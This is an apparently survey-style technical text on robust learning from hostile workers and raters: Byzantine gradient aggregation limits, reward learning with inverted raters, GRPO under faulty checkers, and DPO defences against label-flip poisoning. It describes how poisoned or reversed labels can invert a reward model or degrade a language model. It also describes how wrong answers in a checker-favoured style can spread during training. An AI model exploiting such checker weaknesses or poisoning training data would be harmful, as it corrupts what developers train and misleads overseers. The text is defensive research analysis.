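In the example with 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, the honest mean is 1.0 and the honest variance is about 0.0067. The median of all the values, 0.9, has a squared error of 0.01, or 1.5 times the variance. The mean of all the values, −3.4, has a squared error of 19.36, or about 2,900 times the variance. The attackers could raise that ratio without limit by sending numbers below −10, so the mean has no finite *κ*.

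No rule can have a *κ* below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). Suppose seven of ten workers send 0 and three send 1, with *f* = 3. If the seven are honest, they all agree, so the right side of the inequality is zero and the rule must return exactly 0. But the honest workers might instead be the three who sent 1 and four of those who sent 0. Their mean is then 3/7, their variance is 12/49, and the answer 0 has a squared error of 9/49. Hence *κ* must be at least 3/4, which is *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). For 100 workers, this minimum is 0.125 with ten Byzantine workers, 2 with forty and 24.5 with forty-nine.

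When *f* is small, the trimmed mean's *κ* is within a constant factor of the minimum. Krum and the median do not get this close, because their *κ* stays near a constant even when very few workers are Byzantine. Krum, for instance, returns one worker's gradient, which usually differs from the average. Allouah and colleagues reduce *κ* to the order of *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) with *nearest neighbour mixing*, which replaces each gradient with the average of its *n* − *f* nearest gradients, including itself, before applying the rule.

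Many engineers use *MultiKrum*, which averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients instead of choosing one. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. The proof requires only *n* > 2*f*, and its version of MultiKrum includes one more neighbour in each score than the original Krum did. But when MultiKrum averages *n* − *f* gradients and *n* > 3*f*, its *κ* is at least four times the theoretical minimum.

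### Why one half is the ceiling

The mirror argument for consensus also applies here. If five of ten workers send 0 and the other five send 1, either half may be the honest one, and no finite *κ* lets one answer satisfy both cases.

A better rule or more rounds of training would not help, because the Byzantine half can follow the training procedure faithfully on invented data whose best model is arbitrarily far from the true one. Researchers usually credit this limit to Liu, Gupta and Vaidya's *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021). *Communication with Adversarial Users* (2026), a survey of hostile participants in communication networks, gives the general principle that a system can robustly compute only quantities that stay the same under every manipulation it cannot detect statistically.

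An honest majority is therefore the first anchor of Byzantine-robust learning. The engineer assumes it by choosing a value of *f* below *n*/2, and no one can confirm the choice from the gradients.

### When honest workers hold different data

Honest workers must also resemble one another. Suppose five honest workers send 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 because their data really differ, and two Byzantine workers both send 8. Each of the three 8s has a Krum score of 4, while the middle honest value, 4, has a score of 24. Krum returns 8 because it has the lowest score, although the honest average is 4. The server could not fairly reject 8 as implausible, because an honest worker also sent it.

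How much such differences matter depends on how they change during training. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe them with two constants, *G* and *B*. At every setting of the parameters, the honest gradients must satisfy

average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ *G*² + *B*²‖ḡ‖²,

where gᵢ is an honest worker's gradient and ḡ is the honest average. *G*² allows for disagreement that remains even where the average gradient is zero, because different workers would prefer different final models. *B*² allows disagreement to grow with the average gradient. If half the honest workers send 2 and the other half send 0, the average is 1 and each worker differs from it by 1. With *G* = 0, this requires *B*² = 1.

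Earlier theory mostly set *B* to zero, which rules out some very simple problems. Allouah and colleagues give an example with one parameter *θ* and two workers, whose gradients are *θ* and zero. Their disagreement is *θ*²/4, which has no upper limit, so no value of *G* alone can bound it. Setting *G* = 0 and *B*² = 1 describes the pair exactly.

Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

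*f*/*n* < 1/(2 + *B*²).

| *B*² | Limit on the Byzantine share | Most Byzantine workers among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 49 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 24 |

A simplified version of the proof for *B*² = 1 uses nine workers, of whom up to three may be Byzantine:

- Three workers send gradients that pull the model towards 0.
- Three send gradients that pull it equally hard towards some other point, *z*.
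- Three have data that the model fits equally well at any setting, so their gradients are always zero.

The honest group may consist of the indifferent workers and either those who favour 0 or those who favour *z*. The best model is at 0 in the first case and at *z* in the second. In both cases, half of the honest workers supply the whole gradient and the other half send zero, which *B*² = 1 permits. Because the server receives the same messages in both cases and the distance between 0 and *z* is unlimited, any model it chooses may be arbitrarily bad.

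Two thirds of the workers in this example are honest, but the indifferent ones don't affect the decision, which leaves three against three. A larger *B*² permits a larger share of indifferent workers, so a smaller hostile group can match the honest workers who have a preference. With *B*² = 2 and eight workers, two hostile workers can match two honest ones while the other four are indifferent. The full proof gives the indifferent workers a slight pull and shows that, at or beyond the limit, this pull can be weak enough to let *z* be as far away as the attackers like.

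Below the limit, *G* still causes an error that no algorithm can avoid, proportional to

*G*² × *f*/(*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*).

For 100 workers and *B*² = 1, the fraction is about 0.14 with ten Byzantine workers, 3 with thirty and 33 with thirty-three. Performance can therefore become very poor well before the breakdown point. The error disappears only if *G* = 0, which means that at least one model suits every honest worker. Liu and colleagues state a related condition for exact recovery, called *2f-redundancy*, which requires any *n* − 2*f* honest workers to lead to the same best model as all the honest workers together.

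In an experiment on MNIST, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest workers images of only one digit and added one to nine Byzantine workers, which sent the reverse of their gradients. They tested the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients), each with nearest neighbour mixing. All four failed to converge once the Byzantine share exceeded one quarter. This threshold is well below the old limit of one half, but it is consistent with the new one if *B*² is around 2.

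The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof because it shows only that four rules failed under one extreme division of the data. Those rules might have failed early anyway. The standard guarantee for a rule requires *κB*² < 1, which allows Byzantine shares up to the limit of 1/(2 + *B*²) only if *κ* has its minimum value, *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), and Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that achieves this minimum. For the version of MultiKrum described above, *κ* is at least four times as large, so at *B*² = 1 the guarantee cannot extend beyond a Byzantine share of one sixth, half the theoretical limit.

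Robust learning can still work when honest workers hold very different data. In another test by Allouah and colleagues, seven honest workers held one data point each, and a robust method solved a small regression problem despite three Byzantine workers. The limit applies to the worst problem that a given *G* and *B* allow, and many real problems are easier.

The limit for a particular system is also hard to determine because *G* and *B* describe the honest workers, whom the server cannot identify. Researchers can estimate these constants in an experiment because they decide which workers are honest. In a real attack, Byzantine workers can make the whole group look more uniform or more varied than its honest members are. An assumption about how much honest workers differ therefore has to come from outside the gradients, as does the assumption of an honest majority.

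Assuming that honest workers resemble each other can also hurt training when nobody is hostile. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, trained a model on MNIST with 17 honest workers who held very different data. Robust rules did noticeably worse than plain averaging because they suppress unusual gradients, including those from honest workers with unusual data.

### Recent results on the limits

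Theoretical work in 2026 has mostly made these limits more precise. Ruan and colleagues extend the analysis to gradients that workers estimate from small random samples of their data, as they usually do in practice. Sampling adds noise that makes honest gradients look less alike. If each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients (*momentum*), the error from this noise can vanish as training continues, but the error from differences between workers' data remains. Ruan and colleagues prove that this remaining error is of the order of *κG*²/(1 − *κB*²), and that no better guarantee is possible from a rule's *κ* alone. In their tests with four Byzantine workers out of 17, momentum improved the results under all three attacks, but the robust rules still fell short of an average over the honest workers alone.

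Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, develop methods that need fewer rounds of communication. Their accelerated method is faster but less robust. If a model's error rises 100 times more steeply in some directions than in others, then in the worst-case analysis, ignoring constant factors, ordinary gradient descent can tolerate a Byzantine share of about 1 in 100, and the accelerated method about 1 in 1,000.

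None of these results raises the limit on hostile workers for a server that has only the workers' reports. Methods that tolerate a hostile majority add another anchor. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) requires only one honest worker, but its server must compute a sufficiently accurate gradient of its own from a trusted set. *Supervised Distributed Computing* (2026) permits any hostile share below 100%, for tasks that a reliable supervisor assigns to randomly chosen workers. The supervisor can raise its estimate of the hostile share if the computation fails to produce a correct solution, so it must be able to recognise such a failure.

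*VISTA* (2026) assumes that hostile workers are rational, meaning that they respond to rewards, and adapts the training procedure to their incentives. Even if such workers are in the majority, training can eventually converge as fast as ordinary training. The guarantee would not cover a saboteur who wants to ruin the model whatever the reward.

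## Learning a reward from raters who may report the reverse

Workers in distributed learning send gradients, but people who help train a reward model usually supply comparisons. A rater sees two chatbot answers, or two recordings of a robot, and picks the better one.

Reward models commonly rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives every item *i* a reward *R_i* and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring *i* to *j* depends only on the difference ΔR = *R_i* − *R_j*:

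P(*i* preferred to *j*) = σ(ΔR), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, a rater picks each with probability 0.5. If the first answer's reward is higher by 2, the rater picks it 88% of the time.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater *k* a trust value α_k, which may be negative. (It is unrelated to the honest fraction α.) The model becomes

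P(rater *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = σ(α_k ΔR).

A rater with α_k = 1 follows the ordinary model. A rater with α_k = 0 picks either answer with equal probability, and one with α_k = −1 picks the worse answer 88% of the time in the example above.

This model has the same mirror symmetry because the probability depends only on the product of a rater's trust value and the reward difference, α_k ΔR. Reversing every reward and every trust value gives (−α_k)(−ΔR) = α_k ΔR, so (*R*, α) and (−*R*, −α) fit any set of comparisons equally well. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the raters' comparisons overlap enough, and the largest trust value is fixed at a magnitude of 1, the data determine the reward up to its sign and an added constant. The constant doesn't affect any comparison, but with the wrong sign a robot meant to open the door would learn to keep it shut.

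### Starting from a zero reward

Hosseini and colleagues' method, *TriTrust-PBRL* (the last letters stand for preference-based reinforcement learning), learns the reward and the trust values together in many small steps. It settles the orientation through its starting point:

1. Every item starts with a reward of zero, and every rater starts with the same positive trust.
2. With no reward differences yet, no rater agrees or disagrees with the reward, so the trust values stay where they are. Every label pulls on the reward with equal weight, and the larger camp sets its direction.
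3. Once the rewards differ, trust rises for raters whose choices match them, drifts towards zero for raters who choose at random, and turns negative for raters who consistently choose the opposite.
4. A negative trust value reverses that rater's labels in later steps, which reinforces the direction set in step 2.

The update rule shows why the first direction matters so much. Each comparison changes α_k in proportion to

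(*y* − σ(α_k ΔR)) × ΔR,

where *y* is 1 if the rater chose item *i* and 0 otherwise. Suppose α_k = 0.5 and the current reward puts *i* ahead by 2. The model then predicts that the rater will choose *i* with probability 0.73. If the rater does so, the expression is 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 and trust rises. If the current reward had the opposite sign, the same choice would give 0.73 × (−2) = −1.46 and trust would fall. A rater's apparent honesty therefore depends on which way the reward already points. The zero start has the same role here as the majority vote from which Raykar and Yu start their algorithm.

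Hosseini and colleagues tested this on simulated raters whose true preferences they knew. Each of four raters compared a separate set of 256 pairs, and the researchers ran each mixture of raters 200 times with different random seeds. They counted a run as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one.

| Raters | Correct runs, zero start | Correct runs, large random start |
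|---|---|---|
| 3 honest, 1 noisy | 100% | 18% |
| 3 honest, 1 inverted | 100% | 36% |
| 1 honest, 3 inverted | 0% | 62.5% |

When the rewards start at large random values, they already differ before any label arrives. Raters who happen to agree with these arbitrary differences gain trust, and the feedback between trust and reward then preserves the differences. The 62.5% in the last row is therefore not evidence of robustness to a hostile majority.

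Smaller random starts did little harm. When the typical starting gap between rewards was at most 0.5, about what an ordinary neural network produces, every mixture with an honest majority reached the correct orientation in at least 92% of runs. At a gap of 6, a mixture of three honest raters and one inverted rater did so in only 16% of runs.

A larger experiment covered all 66 ways of dividing ten raters into honest, noisy and inverted ones. When learning started from zero, about 99% of runs were correct if honest raters outnumbered inverted ones. With equal numbers, the result was close to chance, and with more inverted raters than honest ones, the learned reward was reversed. Noisy raters hardly affected this threshold, although many of them could make the result less clear when the numbers of honest and inverted raters were close. Four honest raters can therefore be enough against three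 inverted and three noisy ones, even though they make up only 40% of the group.

TriTrust-PBRL also worked when a simulated robot learned from the reward as training went on. In one task, the robot had to sweep an object into a hole, with three honest raters and one who reported the reverse. TriTrust-PBRL reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the standard method it builds on, stayed near zero because it gives all raters equal weight. RIME, which filters out suspicious individual labels, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate.

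An inverted rater can also be more useful than a noisy one in teaching a simulated figure to walk. With two honest and three noisy raters, the final score after 500 comparisons was 263. Replacing one noisy rater with an inverted one raised it to 533. The same replacement helped in three of the four pairs of groups that Hosseini and colleagues could compare, but the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

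All these hostile raters were simulated, and each behaved the same way throughout. A rater who reversed half of the labels at random ended up with trust near zero, which is appropriate. A Byzantine rater could instead report honestly on most pairs and lie only about the few that matter to the attack. A single trust value per rater cannot represent that behaviour.

### How the sign of *J* decides the outcome of training

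Some training does without comparisons and has a checker mark each answer as right or wrong. The checker may be a person, a set of software tests or another AI model. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what happens when the checker makes mistakes. They study *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common training method with four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
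2. The checker gives each answer a mark of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Let *b* be the probability that the model gives a bad answer, *m* the average mark and *s* the standard deviation of the marks. The checker passes good answers at the true-positive rate, TPR, and bad ones at the false-positive rate, FPR. A good answer then has an average advantage of (TPR − *m*)/*s* and a bad one (FPR − *m*)/*s*. The gap between them is

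(TPR − FPR)/*s* = *J*/*s*,

where *J* is Youden's *J*.

To see how this gap changes the model, write *b* = σ(*z*), where *z* is the number that training adjusts. A small increase in *z* changes the logarithm of a bad answer's probability at the rate 1 − *b*, and that of a good answer at the rate −*b*. GRPO moves *z* in proportion to the average of these rates, each multiplied by the advantage of the answer concerned:

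*b*(1 − *b*) × (bad advantage) − (1 − *b*)*b* × (good advantage) = −*b*(1 − *b*) *J*/*s*.

Since *b* itself changes by *b*(1 − *b*) for each unit of *z*, the probability of a bad answer changes over time at the rate

d*b*/d*t* = −η *J* [*b*(1 − *b*)]²/*s*,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except *J* is positive as long as the model gives both good and bad answers. A positive *J* therefore drives bad answers out and a negative *J* drives good answers out. At *J* = 0 the model only drifts at random.

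Suppose a checker passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so *J* = 0.5. If half of the model's answers are bad, the average mark is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.5. Good answers then have an average advantage of about +0.5 and bad ones about −0.5. A checker that passed 30% of good answers and 80% of bad ones would reverse the signs of these advantages, and the model would get worse as fast as it improves with the first checker.

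Rad and colleagues find that when *J* is positive, errors slow the training down but don't change where it leads. They estimate that training with a checker at *J* = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the one they started with. When *J* is negative, this penalty stops the decline before every answer is bad, but the model still ends up less accurate than the reference model.

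Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran real software tests on each answer and then reversed some of the verdicts at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table gives the average of five runs after 1,410 training steps.

| *J* | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
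|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction at *J* = 0 is clear, and a checker only slightly worse than chance almost wiped out the model's ability. The length limit may explain part of that collapse. The software gave a zero to answers that exceeded it, and Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing models wrote more of these, which would have lowered the real *J* further. The evidence for "rate, not fate" is weaker. All the runs with a positive *J* improved, but they ended at different levels, and two passes through the data are too few to show whether the slower ones would catch up.

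The theory also treats all bad answers alike. Suppose a checker passes 80% of right answers and 10% of most wrong ones, but 95% of wrong answers written in one especially confident style. While that style is rare, *J* is close to 0.7. But those answers get the highest average mark, so training can make them more common, which lowers *J*. If all wrong answers were written this way, *J* would be −0.15. An overseer who measured *J* only at the start would miss the change.

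### When an honest majority is too weak

The sign of *J* depends on how accurate the raters are as well as on how many of them are honest. Suppose that 60% of raters are honest and right 70% of the time, while the other 40% always report the reverse of the truth. A randomly chosen rater marks each answer. A good answer passes only if the rater is honest and right:

TPR = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

A bad answer passes if the rater is honest but mistaken, or inverted:

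FPR = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.58.

So *J* = 0.42 − 0.58 = −0.16, and training makes the model worse even though most raters are honest. The inverted raters outweigh the honest ones because they are more consistent. If that 40% had guessed at random instead, *J* would have been 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and training would have worked, though slowly.

If a fraction α of the raters is honest with accuracy *p* and the rest always report the reverse of the truth, then *J* = 2α*p* − 1. This is positive only if α*p* > 1/2, the same condition a majority vote had to meet with a large group of Byzantine voters.

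| Accuracy of honest raters | Honest fraction needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 50% |
| 90% | more than 56% |
| 80% | more than 63% |
| 70% | more than 71% |
| 60% | more than 83% |

Collecting more votes on each answer makes the majority label less accurate when the condition fails. If six honest and four inverted raters of this kind all vote on every answer and a coin toss breaks ties, the majority is right only about 27% of the time, and *J* falls from −0.16 to about −0.46.

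TriTrust-PBRL would probably fail here too. At a zero reward, each rater's influence is proportional to how far their accuracy is from one half. The six honest raters contribute 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 in the right direction, and the four inverted raters contribute 4 × 0.5 = 2 in the wrong direction. In the ten-rater experiment, the threshold was at equal numbers of honest and inverted raters because Hosseini and colleagues made both groups equally consistent.

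An overseer who knows which rater gave each label can do better by fitting the trust values and then choosing the orientation in which more raters have positive trust. In this example, six raters have positive trust in the correct orientation and four in the reverse, so the overseer chooses correctly. Counting raters gives the right answer here because it ignores how consistent each rater is, but it works only if one person cannot register as several raters.

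### Correcting and discarding labels

Developers of language models often skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model directly to favour the answers that raters chose. Several methods try to protect DPO from bad labels, and they make very different assumptions about how many labels are bad.

*RE-PO*, by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimates how likely each label is to be correct. Let *P* be the probability, according to the model being trained, that the chosen answer really is better, and let *r* be the rater's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

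*w* = *Pr* / (*Pr* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *r*)).

The label counts with weight *w*, and the opposite label with weight 1 − *w*. The method then sets the rater's reliability to the average *w* of their labels. If a rater has *r* = 0.9 and the model gives their choice probability *P* = 0.2, *w* is about 0.69, so the label still counts mostly as given. At *P* = 0.05, *w* drops to about 0.32, and the method trains mostly on the opposite label.

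This formula also has a mirror solution, because replacing *P* by 1 − *P* and *r* by 1 − *r* leaves the probability of the observed choices unchanged. Cao and colleagues initialize every reliability between 0.5 and 1 and start from models that already have reasonable preferences. Their proof that the estimates converge to the raters' true reliabilities assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly right. They set no limit on the share of hostile raters, because their anchor is the model rather than an honest majority. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

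Cao and colleagues found that RE-PO improved on plain DPO when models were trained on MultiPref, a set of comparisons by 227 human raters. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. After an adjustment for length, Llama-3-8B won 41.1% of the comparisons with RE-PO and 36.7% with DPO, while Mistral-7B won 31.8% with RE-PO and 28.8% with DPO. Nobody had organised an attack on the data, so these gains only show that RE-PO helps with ordinary disagreement and carelessness. An earlier method, rDPO, corrects for random reversals but requires knowing their overall rate in advance.

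*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes an attacker who can reverse up to *K* labels of their choice. In the simple class of models it analyses, reversing a label shifts the training gradient by an amount that depends only on how different the two answers are. The defender can therefore calculate which labels would do the most damage if reversed, without knowing whether any have been. The method *Trim-K* discards the *K* most dangerous comparisons, whether or not their labels were reversed, and a softer version gives them less weight.

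In one test, Yang and colleagues reversed the 48,000 most influential of 160,000 comparisons. They measured how far each resulting model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean data, where zero means identical. Plain DPO scored 0.155, the soft version 0.064 and Trim-K 0.018. Trimming helped much less against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen target. There, trimming combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting model scored 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

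The defender has no clean labels in this setting but must know an upper limit, *K*, on the number of reversals. If *K* is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the method discards good data. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the share of corrupted samples, letting an attacker change any fraction ε below one half in any way. If the data cover every relevant situation, the error grows almost in proportion to ε. With thinner coverage, the bound on the error grows with √ε, which is much worse for small attacks. When ε is 0.01, for example, √ε is 0.1.

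It is also possible to limit how far each source strays, instead of how many sources are bad. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, compare each source with an ideal rater and add up the differences between their choice probabilities over *T* rounds. They assume that no source's total exceeds a budget ω. The system's total shortfall from the best possible behaviour is then of the order of

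√(*T*/*M*) + ω,

where *M* is the number of sources. With 10,000 rounds and ω = 30, ignoring constant factors, going from 4 sources to 100 reduces the sum from 80 to 40. No number of sources can bring it below 30, because all of them may err in the same direction.

This assumption suits sources with small, persistent biases but offers little protection against inverted sources. If an ideal rater would choose the better item 90% of the time and an inverted rater chooses it 10% of the time, their probabilities differ by 0.8 in every round. Over 10,000 rounds these differences add up to 8,000, so ω would have to be 8,000 and the guarantee would be almost useless.

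### Raters who lie for their own benefit

A rater may also misreport to pull the model towards their own taste, without wishing to damage it. Suppose a system must choose between two answers. Answer A has 0.5 units of detail and 0.5 units of humour, and B has 0.75 units of detail and no humour. Rater 1 values only detail and rater 2 only humour. If both report truthfully, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the system chooses A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike humour as much as they like detail, their reported value for A drops to zero. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the system chooses B, which rater 1 prefers.

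A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting in this way. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that one strategic rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. They also show that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method for *k* raters achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

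The paper's own method avoids this limit by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to lie. It uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much weight that rater places on each feature of an answer, then takes the median weight for each feature. If three raters give humour weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.5. If the third rater claims a weight of 5 instead, the median stays at 0.5, whereas the mean would rise from 0.53 to 1.9. The third rater could move the median only by claiming less than 0.5, which would move it further from 0.9.

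Because each fitted reward is uncertain, the method then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. This guarantee requires that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the comparisons cover all the behaviours the system might learn, and that the system can vary each feature independently.

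Kleine Buening and colleagues allow for the possibility that every rater misreports when it serves their interests, but they assume that the raters represent the population the system should serve. Their theory does not cover a rater who wants the model to fail, and if applied to one, it would count that rater's wishes as part of the group's welfare.

| Work | What it assumes about bad reports | If the assumption fails |
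|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Honest raters outnumber inverted ones and are about as consistent | The reward is reversed |
| Cao and colleagues | No stated share, but the starting model mostly prefers the better answers | Training may reverse correct labels |
| Yang and colleagues | At most *K* reversed labels, with *K* known | The guarantee lapses |
| Nika and colleagues | Fewer than half of the samples, changed in any way | The guarantee lapses |
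| Shi and colleagues | Any number of imperfect sources, each within a total budget ω | The error grows with the excess |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Any number of self-interested raters, but no saboteurs | The guarantee does not cover the result |

### When dissenters are not hostile

Most of these methods measure raters against a single correct reward, but a rater who consistently disagrees with the majority may just want something different. Suppose three raters prefer short answers and a fourth prefers long ones. TriTrust-PBRL would give the fourth rater negative trust and treat each vote for a long answer as further evidence for short ones. This is worse for the fourth rater than being ignored, because their votes count against what they want. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and restrict negative trust to raters who share an underlying objective.

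*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can come from ambiguous questions, different interpretations and different values, and that pooling the judgments determines which interpretations a model learns about. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines the line between hateful and offensive posts in a dataset with three raters per post, and hypothesizes that reward models suffer from the same problem. It acknowledges that three raters are too few to tell whether someone who disagrees has a different threshold for hatefulness or just misread the post.

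The weight of the objection depends on the task. Whether a program passes its tests is a matter of fact, so a rater who reliably gets it backwards is useful once the overseer flips their answers. For tone, politics or humour, the overseer may have no single standard by which a rater could be honest or dishonest.

One reply is to stop combining the judgments into a single score. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends keeping each rater's labels separate, so that developers can train reward models that represent a range of preferences or a mixture of several. This protects saboteurs as much as dissenters. *NUTMEG* (2025) notes that methods that learn from disagreement generally don't account for mistakes or hostile raters. Its model estimates how competent each rater is while allowing different groups to have different correct answers. It therefore treats a rater who departs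 from their own group at random as unreliable, but preserves the view of a group that consistently differs from the others.

However, a coordinated hostile group is also consistent, and its reports may look just like those of a community with unusual values. Someone still has to decide which groups deserve a say, and they can't do that from the labels alone.

When the overseer is unsure whether a dissenter is hostile, a cautious compromise is to let trust in that rater fall to zero but not below. This gives up the information an inverted rater would have supplied, which helped considerably in the walking task when comparisons were scarce. It also leaves a sincere minority without influence, but at least it doesn't count their votes against them.

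## Small sets of trusted labels and later outcomes

An overseer who can personally check a few items can find the honest direction more directly than by trusting a majority. In the table of five raters, suppose the overseer checks answer 1 and finds it good. If honest raters are right nine times in ten and hostile ones one time in ten, the five votes on that answer have probability 0.9⁵ if block A is honest and 0.1⁵ if block B is. One trusted label therefore moves the odds that block A is honest from even to 59,049 to 1, which no number of further ratings could do.

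Labels from real crowds can fit more than two interpretations, and the error rates of hostile sources can vary. In these cases, the overseer has to narrow down the interpretations before they can use the gold labels to choose among them.

### Short lists of candidate answers

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) consider a dataset in which a fraction α of the points come from the distribution of interest and an attacker may choose the rest. When α is one half or less, no algorithm can guarantee a single good answer. An algorithm may still be able to return a short list that contains a good answer, which is the aim of *list-decodable learning*.

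Suppose that 200 of 1,000 points are honest, so α = 0.2. To pass for the honest group, a hostile group has to be about as large and as tightly clustered. Five groups of 200 fill all 1,000 points, so there are only about 1/α = 5 serious candidates. Hostile points close to the honest group can shift its answer only a little, and the algorithm can separate out those that would shift it more.

The algorithm works roughly as follows:

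1. Fit a separate answer to every data point, but confine all the answers to one small region.
2. Points can now influence one another only by changing the shape of that region. Remove the points that distort it too much.
3. Group the remaining answers into clusters, repeat the process within each cluster, and return one candidate per cluster.

When the task is to estimate an average, Charikar and colleagues prove that one of the candidates is within about σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the truth, where σ limits how widely the honest points scatter in any one direction. At α = 0.2 this is about 3.4σ, ignoring constant factors. The bound doesn't grow with the number of coordinates, provided there are enough points, whereas a single honest point with 10,000 coordinates may be 100σ from the average. When the task is instead to sort items into two classes with a linear rule, the general bound is so loose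 that it guarantees almost nothing.

The overseer needs a trusted set drawn from the honest distribution to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this combination *semi-verified learning*. Choosing among *m* candidates takes on the order of log *m* verified points.

Suppose there are five candidates. The right one matches a gold label 90% of the time, and each rival matches 50% of the time. To compare the right candidate with one rival, score a gold label +1 if only the right candidate matches it, −1 if only the rival does, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is 0.4. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. After *k* gold labels, it puts the probability that the rival ties or wins at no more than

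exp(−2*k* × 0.4²/2²) = exp(−0.08*k*).

With four rivals, the probability of a wrong choice is at most 4 exp(−0.08*k*), which falls below 1% at *k* = 75. This bound does not depend on the size of the crowd, and even a list of 1,000 candidates would need only 144 gold labels for the same guarantee. Hoeffding's bound is also cautious, and if the candidates' matches are independent of one another, about 20 labels would probably be enough for the list of five.

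The choice requires many more gold labels when a rival is nearly right. If one of the rivals matched 80% of the gold labels instead of 50%, the same bound would require about 1,200 labels. An attacker can create such a rival by reporting honestly on most items and lying on only a few.

Charikar and colleagues point out that the relation also works in reverse. If a method needs only three verified points and the overseer has none, the overseer can draw random triples from the untrusted data and run the method on each. If a fraction α = 0.2 of the data is honest, a triple is entirely honest with probability 0.008, so 500 triples include at least one honest triple about 98% of the time. The overseer then has 500 answers but cannot tell which are good.

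A short list has limited accuracy, since its best candidate may still be some distance from the truth. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can fix this when the honest points follow a bell curve with the same known spread in every direction. To bring the error down to ε (in units of that spread), the list needs about

*L* = exp(log²(1/α)/ε²)

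candidates, and choosing among them takes about log(*L*)/ε² trusted points. Neither number depends on how many coordinates each point has. At α = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, ignoring constant factors, this comes to about 2,200 candidates and 31 trusted points. Averaging trusted points alone would take about 4,000 of them if each had 1,000 coordinates. The saving is theoretical for now, because the number of untrusted points the algorithm needs grows exponentially with *L*, and no real dataset is that large.

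### A manager and a mostly hostile crowd

Steinhardt and colleagues apply the same idea to a crowd of raters. A manager wants to find the best items, say the top fifth, in a large collection. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the others may collude with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave.

It would be natural to look for groups of raters who agree with each other. But if each rater sees a small random selection from a huge collection, two raters will almost never have rated the same item. The algorithm therefore works with the whole table of ratings at once:

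1. Each rater scores a random selection of items.
2. The algorithm estimates, for every rater, which items that rater would have put in the top fifth after seeing the whole collection. To fill the gaps, it looks for a table with a simple overall structure, because the rows of reliable raters should be nearly identical.
3. The manager rates a random selection of items.
4. The algorithm scores each row by how highly the manager rated the items in that row's top fifth. It averages the best-scoring rows, as many as there are reliable raters, and turns the average into a definite set of items.

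Reliable raters form one large group with similar rows, and at most 1/α groups of that size can exist. The manager's ratings are in effect used to choose among these groups.

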